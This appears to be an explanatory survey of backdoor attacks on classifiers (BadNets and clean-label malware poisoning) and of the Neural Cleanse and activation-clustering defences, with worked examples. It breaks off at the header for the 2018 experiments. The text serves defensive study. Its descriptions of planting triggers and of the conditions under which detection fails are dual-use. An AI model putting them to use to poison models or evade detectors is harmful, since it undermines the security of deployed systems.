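# Neural Cleanse and Activation Clustering: Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks and in Tree Ensembles

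## Backdoors, neural networks and boosted trees

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. In a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, a backdoor usually sends every input with the trigger to one class chosen by the attacker, the target class. The trigger can be a patch of pixels in a photograph or a few fixed values in the columns of a table. The model works normally on inputs without the trigger, so testing it on ordinary data gives little or no warning.

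Researchers developed Neural Cleanse and activation clustering to detect backdoors in neural networks, mostly image classifiers. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger from a trained model, while activation clustering tries to pick out the training examples that planted the backdoor. But many of the classifiers that an attacker would most like to fool work on tables of numbers, and many of those are ensembles of decision trees.

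### The BadNets recipe

The standard method for creating a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. In their scenario, a user pays an outside firm to train a neural network and checks its accuracy on held-out data before accepting it. The dishonest firm picks a random share of the training images, stamps the trigger on copies of them, gives the copies the label it wants, adds them to the training set and trains the network that the user specified. Training is close to ordinary, although in some runs Gu and colleagues had to change the step size or the batch size to make the training error converge.

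Their first test used handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images, as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of making the network misread one digit as another. The error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained on clean data, and at least 99.91% of the triggered images received the attacker's label.

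The second figure is usually expressed as the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) rightly exclude the target class from the test set. If the target class is 7, classifying a triggered 7 as a 7 is not evidence that the trigger works.

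A second experiment used American traffic signs. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and the attack aimed to make the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. It worked on 90% to 94% of triggered stop signs, and on a photograph of a real stop sign near the researchers' office with a yellow Post-it stuck to it. Average accuracy on clean images stayed close to the honestly trained network's 90%. But in the network trained with the bomb trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user who checked each class separately might well have noticed.

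In the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues also found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the image. Activation clustering depends on roughly this kind of trace.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example also makes a classifier give a wrong answer, but nobody has tampered with the model. The attacker computes a small change tailored to one input, which pushes that input over a decision boundary. With a backdoor, the attacker first picks a pattern and then changes the model through its training so that the same pattern works on any input.

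A universal adversarial patch is a single pattern that fools an untouched model on many inputs. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, liken it to a "ghost" backdoor, an intrinsic property of a model that may be clean. They name two differences from a planted backdoor. The attacker cannot choose what the patch looks like, because the model determines it, and the patch usually succeeds much less often than a trigger, particularly when the attacker wants one specific class. If clean models also have patterns that push many inputs into one class, finding such a pattern does not prove that anyone planted it. A detector needs further evidence, such as a pattern that is suspiciously small.

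### What the defender holds

Defences differ in what they require the defender to have. Neural Cleanse is for a defender who has a finished model and a modest amount of trustworthy data, but not the data used to train the model. A company that downloads a pretrained network is in this position, and so is the user in the BadNets story. Even if that user supplied the training images herself, inspecting her own copy would not help, because the dishonest firm added the poisoned images on its own machines.

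The other defender trains the model in-house on data from outside sources, and so can trust the training procedure but not the data. Activation clustering is meant for this defender, who trains a model on the suspect data and then uses the model's internal response to each example to look for a group of examples that does not belong.

Someone with the training data can train a model and, if they also have some clean data, examine that model too, but someone with only the model cannot recover the training data.

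### Poisoning with correct labels

In the BadNets attack, the poisoned examples have wrong labels, so a person who looked at a stop sign labelled as a speed limit would notice the error. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker avoids this by adding the trigger to training examples without making their labels wrong.

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, show why malware detectors are vulnerable to backdoors. Security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and they get many of them from platforms where anyone can submit a program and a pool of existing antivirus engines labels it. Because the attacker doesn't control the labels, he cannot get malware into the training set marked "benign". He can, however, build the trigger into harmless programs and submit those, and the engines will correctly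 label them benign. A detector trained on these programs learns to treat the trigger as evidence of harmlessness. The attacker then builds the same trigger into his malware to evade detection.

The detector has only two classes, and the attacker's target is always "benign". The defender therefore doesn't have to work out which class is the target, as they would with a hundred kinds of traffic sign.

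Correct labels make the attack harder. Severi and colleagues point out that the poisoned files compete with the clean files around them, and with all the features the attacker does not control, for influence over the decision boundary. The attack's success also depends heavily on its setup. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, poisoned 1% of the training data of tree-based malware classifiers and got attack success rates from about 6% to about 99% on one dataset, depending on the trigger values and which benign files they put the trigger in. They count only malware that a clean model detects, which is stricter and more sensible than counting all malware, because the rest would have evaded detection without the backdoor.

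Each file in that study's dataset is a row of 2,381 numbers, and the trigger consists of fixed values for 17 of them rather than an image patch.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function φ:

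```
a_i = φ(W_i · a_(i−1) + b_i)
```

Here a_0 is the input, W_i and b_i are the weights and constants learned in training, and the numbers in a_i are the activations of layer i. The digit classifier in *BadNets* turns an image of 28 by 28 pixels into 512 activations in its last hidden layer, and from these it computes ten probabilities, one per digit.

Two properties of this network matter for detecting backdoors. First, every step is differentiable almost everywhere, so for any image one can compute how much the probability of "7" would rise or fall if a given pixel became slightly brighter. The calculation that adjusts weights during training can therefore also adjust an input, or a trigger, to push the network towards a chosen class. Second, the network represents every input as 512 activations before it computes the class probabilities. One can compare images by these activations, which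 tend to be similar for images that look different but are classified the same way for the same reason.

### What a boosted ensemble computes

A decision tree sends an input through a sequence of threshold tests, such as whether one column exceeds a certain value, until it reaches an end point, a leaf. In gradient-boosted trees each leaf holds a number, and the model adds up the numbers from many small trees. For an input x and K trees the sum, called the margin, is

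```
F(x) = η·f_1(x) + η·f_2(x) + … + η·f_K(x)
```

where f_k(x) is the number in the leaf that x reaches in tree k, and η is the learning rate, a factor that keeps any single tree from counting too much. This is the standard definition. Software libraries usually add a constant starting value, and many store the leaf numbers with η already multiplied in, which makes no difference here. With two classes, the formula 1/(1 + e^(−F)) turns the margin into a probability. With more classes, the model typically keeps a separate sum for each.

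Boosting builds its trees in sequence and trains each new tree to correct the errors of those before it, as *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) explains. With the usual loss for two classes, the error for a training file is its label (1 for malware, 0 for benign) minus the ensemble's current predicted probability that it is malware. In a random forest, the other common kind of tree ensemble, each tree is trained independently on a random part of the data.

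This suggests roughly how boosted trees learn a backdoor. If many poisoned benign files still have a probability of 0.3, and hence an error of −0.3, and all of them share the trigger's values in a few columns, the next tree can easily reduce the error by splitting on those columns.

An invented malware detector shows the arithmetic. It has two trees, a learning rate of 0.5 and three columns: the file's entropy (how random its bytes look, from 0 to 8), the number of functions the file imports, and its size.

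```
Tree 1
  entropy ≤ 7.0                       leaf 1a   −1.2
  entropy > 7.0 and imports < 15      leaf 1b   +2.0
  entropy > 7.0 and imports ≥ 15      leaf 1c   +0.4

Tree 2
  size > 900 KB                       leaf 2a   −0.8
  size ≤ 900 KB and entropy > 6.5     leaf 2b   +1.0
  size ≤ 900 KB and entropy ≤ 6.5     leaf 2c   −0.6
```

A file with entropy 7.4, 8 imports and a size of 300 KB reaches leaf 1b in the first tree and leaf 2b in the second. Its margin is 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.5, which gives a malware probability of about 0.82.

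If the entropy changes from 7.4 to 7.3, every test has the same result, so the file reaches the same two leaves and the margin is still exactly 1.5. The derivative of the margin is zero with respect to entropy and the other two columns, so a gradient-based optimiser would have no direction to move in.

A larger change, padding the file to 950 KB and giving it 40 imports, sends it to leaves 1c and 2a instead. The margin becomes 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.2, the probability drops to about 0.45, and the detector lets the file through. Neither change is enough alone, since padding leaves a margin of 0.6 and the extra imports leave 0.7. The model computes the same function wherever the values of leaves 1c and 2a came from, but this pair of column values is a trigger if they came from poisoned training files and only a weakness of a clean model if they came from ordinary training.

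The only intermediate result between the input and the margin is the list of leaves that the file reached, here (1b, 2b). Nothing in this calculation corresponds to the 512 activations of the digit network.

### Why tree ensembles matter here

Data about malware, fraud, insurance claims and network traffic mostly come as tables, and boosted trees are common on all of them. *TNF based Spectral Embedding for Effective Application of Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2026) sorts car-insurance claims into fraud and non-fraud with five kinds of model, three of which are versions of gradient boosting. For network intrusions, *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives XGBoost, a widely used boosting library, a score of 0.97 on a public traffic dataset, against 0.95 for a random forest and 0.92 for a support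 vector machine, an older type of classifier. (The score is macro-averaged F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and weights every class equally.)

Boosted trees are no longer the best method for tabular data in general. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) launched *TabArena*, a public leaderboard over 51 datasets. They still called boosted trees strong contenders, but neural networks had caught up when given enough time for tuning. Tabular foundation models have since taken the top places. These are networks pretrained on many tables, mostly synthetic, that make predictions on a new table without further training. In the October 2026 leaderboards that Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *TabAbax*, a tuned ensemble of models from LightGBM, another boosting library, ranks 25th of 99 entries on TabArena and 19th of 41 on BeyondArena, a newer suite of 142 datasets.

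Averages over many small datasets are less informative about security data, though. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared untuned models on 1,815 tables small enough for TabPFN, an early foundation model. The three kinds of model nearly tied, with boosted trees doing best on 31.6% of the tables, ordinary neural networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%.

*Beyond IID* (2026), the paper that introduced BeyondArena, reports that the open foundation models it tested compete well or lead on tables of up to 100,000 rows, while trees and conventional networks remain ahead on larger ones. Some of its authors work at Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, so they had no commercial reason to want the result on larger tables. EMBER 2018, the malware dataset that Utomo and colleagues drew on, has 600,000 labelled training rows. Trees and conventional networks may not keep their lead,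 since *TabPFN-3* (2026) presents a successor to TabPFN built for large tables. For now, malware and fraud detectors made of boosted trees are common, and Utomo and colleagues attacked a model of this kind.

Neither detection method suits boosted tree ensembles without changes. Neural Cleanse follows gradients to find a candidate trigger for each class and then compares the classes, so it needs a differentiable model and enough classes for one to stand out. Activation clustering needs a hidden layer. A boosted ensemble that separates malware from benign files, or fraudulent claims from honest ones, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, two classes and no hidden layer. It remains open whether the ideas behind the two methods can work without the features they now require, or whether a tree ensemble contains something that could replace those features.

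## How Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger

Neural Cleanse tests a trained network one class at a time. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign almost every image to that class. If one class needs a far smaller pattern than the rest, the defender concludes that the network has a backdoor targeting that class and treats the pattern as an estimate of the trigger.

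Wang, Yao and colleagues published the method in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), along with three ways to repair a backdoored network. This kind of reconstruction, generally called trigger search, has since grown into a family of methods. It did well in TrojAI, a multi-year programme on backdoor detection run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls it "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitive rounds, especially once the models became larger, though it takes a lot of computation.

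### The shortcut premise

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. To make a clean network classify every digit as a 7, a single pattern has to override the features of all the other digits, so it will probably have to cover a good part of the image. If the network has a backdoor with 7 as its target class, a few pixels in a corner are enough. Wang and colleagues describe the backdoor as a shortcut from all the other regions into the target region.

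Let δ_t be the size of the smallest change that makes the network assign any input to class t, and let |T| be the size of a trigger T that targets t. The premise of the method is then

```
δ_t  ≤  |T|  ≪  δ_i      for every clean class i
```

If the trigger works on all inputs, it is itself a change that sends any input to t, so the smallest such change can't be larger than the trigger. Neural Cleanse also makes the empirical assumption that sending every input to a clean class takes a much larger change. Wang and colleagues support this assumption with experiments and by arguing that an attacker will keep the trigger small to avoid notice.

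Wang and colleagues also assume that most classes are clean, because the method judges each class by comparison with the others.

### Finding the smallest pattern for one class

The search needs a formula for putting a trigger on an image. Wang and colleagues use two arrays, a pattern Δ that holds colours and a mask m that determines how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel. An image x becomes

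```
x' = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ
```

with the calculation done separately for each pixel. Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it completely. Values in between mix the two: if a pixel has brightness 40, the pattern has 255 and the mask is 0.8, the result is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 255 = 212. The three colour channels of a pixel share one mask value. Real triggers, such as the square in *BadNets*, have masks of only zeros and ones, but a mask that can take any value between them is differentiable, so an optimiser can adjust it gradually.

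For a chosen class y_t, the search then solves

```
minimise over m and Δ:   ℓ(y_t, f(x')) + λ·|m|      for x in X
```

Here f is the network, X is the set of clean images, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of error that is small when the network gives y_t a high probability. |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of all its values. For a mask of zeros and ones, this is the number of pixels replaced. The colours in Δ don't affect |m|.

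The network's weights stay fixed. The Adam optimiser follows the gradient of this sum and changes only the mask and the pattern. In the released search program, *visualizer.py* (Wang, 2018), Adam adjusts an unrestricted number u for each pixel, and the program computes the mask from it as m = ½ + ½·tanh(u). Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the mask stays between 0 and 1. The program treats the colours in the same way.

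The weight λ controls how strongly the search favors a small mask over a reliable pattern. The mask stays larger than necessary if λ is too low, and shrinks until the pattern stops working if λ is too high. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the pattern sends more than 99% of the clean images to the chosen class, and they found that detection was not sensitive to this threshold.

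In the program, λ starts at zero, so the search first looks for any pattern that works, however large. Once the success rate has been at least 99% for ten steps in a row, the program sets λ to a small positive value. After that, it multiplies λ by 1.5 after ten successive steps at or above 99%, and divides it by about 1.84 after ten successive steps below 99%. (These are the default settings.) λ therefore falls faster than it rises. The program keeps the smallest mask that has reached 99%, and stops early once λ has both risen and fallen and the best mask has almost stopped shrinking.

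The search therefore normally finds a working pattern for every class, clean or not. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) shows this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The pattern found for the attacked class succeeded on 99.3% to 99.5% of images under four kinds of backdoor, compared with 99.6% for a clean model. A high success rate is thus no evidence of a backdoor, but the masks were much smaller in the backdoored models, with sizes of 575 to 4,896 compared with 9,875 in the clean model.

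The mask size is also only an estimate. Gradient descent can fail to find the smallest possible mask, so the norm it returns for a class may be larger than the true δ.

### Comparing the classes

The defender repeats the search for every class, which gives N masks for a network with N classes, and then checks whether any mask is suspiciously small. No fixed threshold works for every network, because a mask of size 100 is large for a 28 by 28 pixel digit but tiny for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph.

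Wang and colleagues use an outlier test based on medians. Suppose the searches on a ten-class network give masks with these norms, which are invented for the example:

```
norm                   12    60    65    70    72    75    78    80    85    90
distance from median   61.5  13.5  8.5   3.5   1.5   1.5   4.5   6.5   11.5  16.5
```

The median norm lies halfway between 72 and 75, at 73.5. The second row gives each norm's distance from it. The median of those distances, the median absolute deviation or MAD, is halfway between 6.5 and 8.5, at 7.5. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by the scaled MAD:

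```
anomaly index = |norm − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)
```

The factor 1.4826 makes the scaled MAD equal to the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. In the example, the scaled MAD is 11.1, so the class with norm 12 has an index of 61.5 / 11.1, or about 5.5. Wang and colleagues flag a class as infected if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median, and this class meets both conditions. The class with the next smallest norm, 60, has an index of only 1.2. The test ignores classes with unusually large masks, because a large mask only means that it is hard to make the model predict that class.

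The same class would stand out much less with the mean and standard deviation, because a single extreme value affects them strongly but has little effect on a median. The norm of 12 lowers the mean to 68.7 and raises the standard deviation to almost 22, so that norm is only 2.6 standard deviations below the mean.

The test needs enough classes to compare. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) prove in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that the index is always 0.67 when there are only two classes.

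Wang and colleagues justify the threshold of 2 by saying that a value beyond it has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. This holds at best for a single class considered alone. If mask norms were normally distributed, about 2.3% of clean classes would have norms low enough to be flagged by chance, and a clean network with 43 independent classes would have roughly a 63% chance of at least one false flag. The clean networks in the 2019 experiments had fewer false flags than this predicts, which suggests that their mask norms were not normally distributed. The threshold is best seen as a rule of thumb that worked on those networks.

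### The 2019 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six backdoored networks. They trained four using the BadNets attack: one for MNIST handwritten digits, one for German traffic signs (GTSRB), and two for recognising faces (YouTube Face and PubFig). For each of the four, they picked a target class at random and used a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger, covering roughly 1% of the image. Poisoned images made up 10% to 20% of the training data. Each attack succeeded more than 97% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 2.62 percentage points.

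The other two networks, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, came from the researchers who developed an earlier attack, the Trojan Attack. It doesn't need the original training data. The attacker chooses particular neurons in a trained network, designs a trigger that activates them as strongly as possible, and retrains the network to connect them with the target class. Each trigger covered 7% of the image. One was a square, and the other was text with a symbol, like a watermark.

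All six infected networks had an anomaly index above 3, while the matching clean networks were below 2. In every infected network, the target class had the smallest mask.

These searches used the training images, which the method's intended users don't have. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with half of the test images, and again every infected network scored above 3 and every clean one below 2. Six networks are a small sample, and four of them had nearly the same trigger. Qiu and colleagues later found deeper networks that the index misclassified.

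The method was less precise about which classes were infected. In YouTube Face it flagged 23 uninfected classes along with the true target, and in Trojan Square it flagged one uninfected class. Wang and colleagues don't regard this as a problem, because the extra classes really are easier to reach than the rest and a defender can repair them with little downside. That is reasonable if the defender only wants a safer network, but someone who wants to identify the attacker's target in YouTube Face is left with 24 candidates. The false candidates may be what Reese and colleagues call "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model develops by learning a misleading association from ordinary data, such as one between cows and grassy backgrounds.

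### How close the recovered triggers were

The search found masks smaller than the real triggers in all six networks, as expected from the premise. The size difference depended on the attack.

| Network | Classes | Norm of the true trigger | Norm of the recovered mask | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12 | 0.81 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
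| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 | 0.12 |

In the four BadNets networks, the recovered trigger appeared in the same corner as the original and looked roughly like it, but some pixels were missing and, on colour images, some weren't white. Wang and colleagues explain that the network may not have learned the square's exact shape and colour, so a slightly different pattern sets off the backdoor more effectively. They also say that the penalty on the mask removes any pixel the backdoor doesn't need.

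In the two Trojan networks, the recovered trigger was in a different place from the original, looked nothing like it, and was about eleven times smaller in one network and six times smaller in the other. All six recovered triggers, including these two, succeeded on more than 97.5% of images. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Trojan triggers differ because the Trojan Attack disturbs neurons besides the ones it targets, which makes the network vulnerable to a wide range of patterns, and the search finds one of the smallest.

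The last column of the table compares the neurons that the two triggers rely on. For each trigger, Wang and colleagues took the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most, then divided the number in both sets by the number in either, so identical sets would score 1. The low values for the Trojan networks show that a defender can find a pattern that produces the target class while learning little about how the attacker's trigger works. This is a problem for two of the three repairs.

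### What the search costs

The search takes longer when a model has more classes. On a single Nvidia Titan X graphics card, searching the YouTube Face model took an average of 14.6 seconds per class and 5.2 hours for all 1,283 classes. For the much larger Trojan networks, a full search over 2,622 classes could take up to 17 days.

Wang and colleagues noticed that the search finds an approximate mask within the first few iterations and spends most of the remaining time refining it. In their faster version, they run all the searches briefly, rank the classes by mask size, and stop when the set of 100 classes with the smallest masks has stayed mostly the same for ten iterations. They then finish the search for those 100 classes and for 100 others picked at random, to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes.

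On YouTube Face, the brief searches took 35 minutes and the full ones 44, about 1.3 hours in all. The anomaly index hardly changed (3.92 instead of 3.91), and the number of false flags fell from 23 to 9. The results for the Trojan networks come from this faster version.

### Three repairs

Wang and colleagues point out that discarding a network after finding a backdoor may not be practical, for instance if nobody else offers a model for the task and the training data are unavailable. They propose three repairs that use the recovered trigger.

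The simplest defense is a filter, which leaves the network unchanged and checks each incoming image. It measures the average activation of the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that the recovered trigger activates most, and rejects the image if that average is above a threshold. When the threshold was set so that 5% of clean images were wrongly rejected, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of triggered images in each of the BadNets networks, and 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan networks.

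Neuron pruning disables the neurons that respond to the recovered trigger. The defender ranks neurons by how much more active they are on triggered images than on clean ones, then sets their outputs to zero in that order until the recovered trigger no longer works. In the traffic-sign network, removing 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero and lowered accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. The top 1% of neurons alone had been enough to activate the backdoor, so the network evidently had many redundant ways to produce the same output.

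How well pruning works depends heavily on which layer is pruned. The second-to-last layer of the YouTube Face network has only 160 neurons, many of which are used for both the backdoor and ordinary recognition, and pruning it lowered accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead brought attack success below 1% in all four BadNets networks, while removing at most 8% of neurons and lowering accuracy by less than 0.8 percentage points.

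On Trojan Square, pruning 30% of the neurons reduced the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. A real defender would have only the recovered trigger to test with, and so would conclude that the repair had mostly succeeded.

Unlearning, the third repair, retrains the network to give the right answer even when the trigger is present. Wang and colleagues took a clean 10% sample of the original training data, stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of it, kept the correct labels, and trained for one pass through the sample. For PubFig, which has few images, they used the whole training set. The table shows the success rate of the attacker's original trigger before and after unlearning, along with a control in which they retrained on clean images alone.

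| Network | Attack success before | After unlearning | After clean images only | Accuracy before | Accuracy after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.90% | 0.57% | 93.37% | 98.54% | 97.69% |
| GTSRB | 97.40% | 0.14% | 95.69% | 96.51% | 92.91% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 95.10% | 97.50% | 97.90% |
| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 93.30% | 95.69% | 97.38% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 10.91% | 70.80% | 79.20% |
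| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 71.40% | 78.80% |

For the BadNets networks, the control is strong evidence that trigger search helped, because training on clean images alone hardly weakened the backdoor. The search helped much less for the Trojan networks, where clean images alone removed most or all of the backdoor. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Trojan Attack depends on a few precisely tuned neurons, which any further training disturbs, whereas BadNets training spreads the backdoor over all the layers.

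The traffic-sign network lost 3.6 points of accuracy, the largest loss in the table. It lost even more when retrained on clean images alone, ending at 92.02%, so the short retraining probably caused the loss, not the stamped images. The Trojan networks became more accurate because the attack had lowered their accuracy from the 77.2% of the original network they were made from.

Unlearning gave the best results of the three methods. It takes more computation than pruning, but only a tenth to a hundredth as much as training from scratch. Applying it to the falsely flagged classes as well reduced accuracy by less than 1%. But after several more years of research, Reese and colleagues still call complete removal unsolved, because a defender can't be sure that no weakness remains.

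### Limits found by the authors

Wang and colleagues also looked for attacks that break their assumptions. A complicated trigger might do so, because the optimiser could fail to find it. They replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels in all four BadNets networks, and Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in each network.

Large triggers did cause failures, because the target class doesn't stand out if |T| is no longer much smaller than the masks of clean classes. On the traffic signs, Wang and colleagues gradually enlarged the white square from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16, a quarter of the image. Beyond 14 by 14 the recovered mask was about as large as those of clean classes, and the anomaly index fell below the threshold.

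The limit on trigger size depends on the task. The method found triggers covering up to 39% of the image in YouTube Face, but only up to 18% in MNIST. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes. With more classes, a pattern has to change more of the image to make the model assign every input to one clean class, so a larger trigger can still be small by comparison. They argue that people are more likely to notice a large trigger, but propose no change to the algorithm to detect one. They concede that an attacker may find a large trigger that is hard to see.

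An attacker can also infect many classes, each with its own trigger. On the traffic signs, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes were infected. The method still worked with up to 3 of 10 classes infected in MNIST, 24 of 65 in PubFig and 375 of 1,283 in YouTube Face.

The ten invented masks from earlier show how this happens. If the classes with norms 60, 65 and 70 also have backdoors and their masks shrink to 12, the median is still 73.5, but the MAD rises from 7.5 to 14 and the index of the infected classes drops from 5.5 to about 3. If the class with norm 72 is infected too and its mask also shrinks to 12, the median falls to 43.5, the MAD rises to 31.5, and the index drops to 0.67, so the test flags none of the five infected classes.

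The searches still succeed in this situation. In the traffic-sign experiment, every infected class had a smaller mask than every clean one, and the recovered triggers looked like the originals. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that a cautious defender inspect the recovered triggers by eye, or skip the test and apply unlearning to every class. When they infected all 43 classes and applied unlearning to each, the average attack success rate fell to 2.83%.

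Several triggers can also share one target class. Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers with the same target, each a white square in a different position on the traffic signs. The search returns only one pattern per class, so one round of detection and repair fixed only one trigger. They repeated the process, and after three rounds the attack success rate of every trigger was below 5%.

A backdoor that works only from some source classes is harder to detect. For example, a trigger might turn stop signs into speed-limit signs but have no effect on other signs. The search looks for a pattern that works on images from all classes, so the attacker's trigger is not a solution, and δ_t can be much larger than |T|. Wang and colleagues propose running a separate search for every pair of source and target classes, using only images from the source class, and then applying the same outlier test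 to the pairs. They tried this on one MNIST network with one infected pair and successfully detected and repaired the backdoor.

Searching by pairs multiplies the computation by about N. The traffic signs would require 43 × 42 = 1,806 searches instead of 43. YouTube Face would require more than 1.6 million, which would take about nine months on the same card at 14.6 seconds each. Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer scheme could reduce the factor from N to log N, but they left testing it to future work.

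Neural Cleanse tests only image classifiers and lists other kinds of data as the first open question. According to the paper, the basic idea should carry over, because an infected class should be easier to reach than a clean one for any kind of input. Applying it to other data would require a new measure of how small a change is and a new formula for adding a trigger, since blending pixels makes sense only for images.

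## How activation clustering finds poisoned training data

Activation clustering checks whether a network trained on suspect data has activations that form one group or two for the examples in each labeled class. A second group is suspicious because it may consist of images from another class that an attacker relabeled.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, designed activation clustering for a defender who controls the training but not the data. Unlike Neural Cleanse, it needs no data known to be clean. Chen and colleagues considered this its main advantage, since one earlier set of defences had assumed that the defender had 10,000 to 60,000 trusted images for MNIST, whose whole training set has 60,000.

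### Same label, different reasons

Activation clustering assumes that genuine and poisoned inputs produce different activations in a backdoored network's last hidden layer, even when the network gives them the same label. For example, the network classifies a genuine speed-limit sign as a speed limit because it looks like one, but classifies a stop sign with a yellow sticker the same way because it detects the features of a stop sign together with the trigger, the sticker.

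Activation clustering can find poisoned data because very different activations can produce the same answer. Suppose the last hidden layer had only two activations, one for the strokes of a 7 and one for the trigger, and the network's score for "7" were their sum. A genuine 7 with activations (6, 0) and a triggered 1 with activations (0, 6) would both score 6, so no one could tell them apart by score, but as points on a plane they are about 8.5 apart.

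Chen and colleagues plotted the activations of several classes in three dimensions. In each poisoned class, the points formed two separate clouds, one of poisoned examples and one of genuine ones, while an unpoisoned class of film reviews formed a single cloud.

### From the training set to two clusters

The defender first trains a network on the whole training set, including any poison, so that the network learns the backdoor if there is one. The defender then runs every training example through the trained network and records the activations of the last hidden layer. In tests on MNIST, using this layer alone worked better than including earlier ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that early layers represent simple features such as edges, which are little help in detecting poison and add noise.

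Next, the defender groups the activations by class. In the paper's text, an example's class is its label, but in the pseudocode it is the network's prediction. The two differ only for training examples that the network gets wrong. Poisoned examples that the network has learned end up in the target class either way.

A layer can have hundreds or thousands of activations, and in so many dimensions the distances between points become too similar for clustering to work well. The defender therefore reduces the activations in each group to ten numbers per example with independent component analysis, which finds combinations of activations that are as statistically independent as possible. This worked better than the more common principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. Using six or fourteen components gave about the same results as using ten.

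Finally, 2-means clustering splits each group in two. The algorithm starts with two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Chen and colleagues compared 2-means with three more elaborate clustering algorithms and found it the best in speed and accuracy.

But 2-means always returns two clusters, whether or not the class contains poison. The defender still has to decide if the split means anything.

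### Deciding whether a cluster is poison

Chen and colleagues propose three decision rules. The most reliable in their tests was exclusionary reclassification, in which the defender removes a cluster from the training set, trains a new network on the rest, and has the new network classify the removed examples. The score is

```
ExRe = l / p
```

where l is the number of removed examples that the new network assigns to their own label, and p is the number it assigns to the most common other class. A score below 1 means that the cluster is probably poison, and that the most common other class is probably its source.

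In an invented example, 2-means splits 1,000 training images labelled "7" into clusters of 850 and 150. The defender retrains the network without the 150, and the new network classifies 138 of them as 6, six as 7, four as 2 and two as 0. With l = 6 and p = 138, the score is 6 / 138, or about 0.04, so the cluster apparently consists of 6s with a trigger. If all 1,000 images were genuine, the clusters might have 540 and 460 images. After retraining without the 460, the new network might classify 410 of them as 7, 30 as 1, 15 as 9 and five as 2. The score would be 410 / 30, or about 13.7, and the defender would keep the 460 images.

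The new network classifies a triggered 6 as a 6 because it was not trained on triggered images labeled "7". This works only if the removed cluster contains nearly all the poison. Otherwise, the new network could learn the backdoor again. The method also requires the poisoned images to be mislabeled, so it would not expose clean-label poisoning. Its main practical drawback is having to train another network.

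The second rule, relative size, needs no retraining. If 15% of a class is poisoned and 2-means separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones, the smaller cluster contains about 15% of the class, whereas a clean class tends to split more evenly. The defender sets a limit on how much of a class an attacker could plausibly have poisoned and flags any cluster below that limit.

The third rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well the points fit their clusters. For one point it is

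```
s = (b − a) / max(a, b)
```

where a is the point's average distance to the others in its own cluster and b its average distance to the points in the other cluster. If a is 2 and b is 5, the score is 0.6. A point that is equally far from both scores 0. The defender averages the score over the class, and a high average suggests that there really are two groups. Assuming that the attacker poisoned less than half of the class, the smaller cluster is the poison. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 for a defender who has no clean data to compare with.

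### The 2018 experiments

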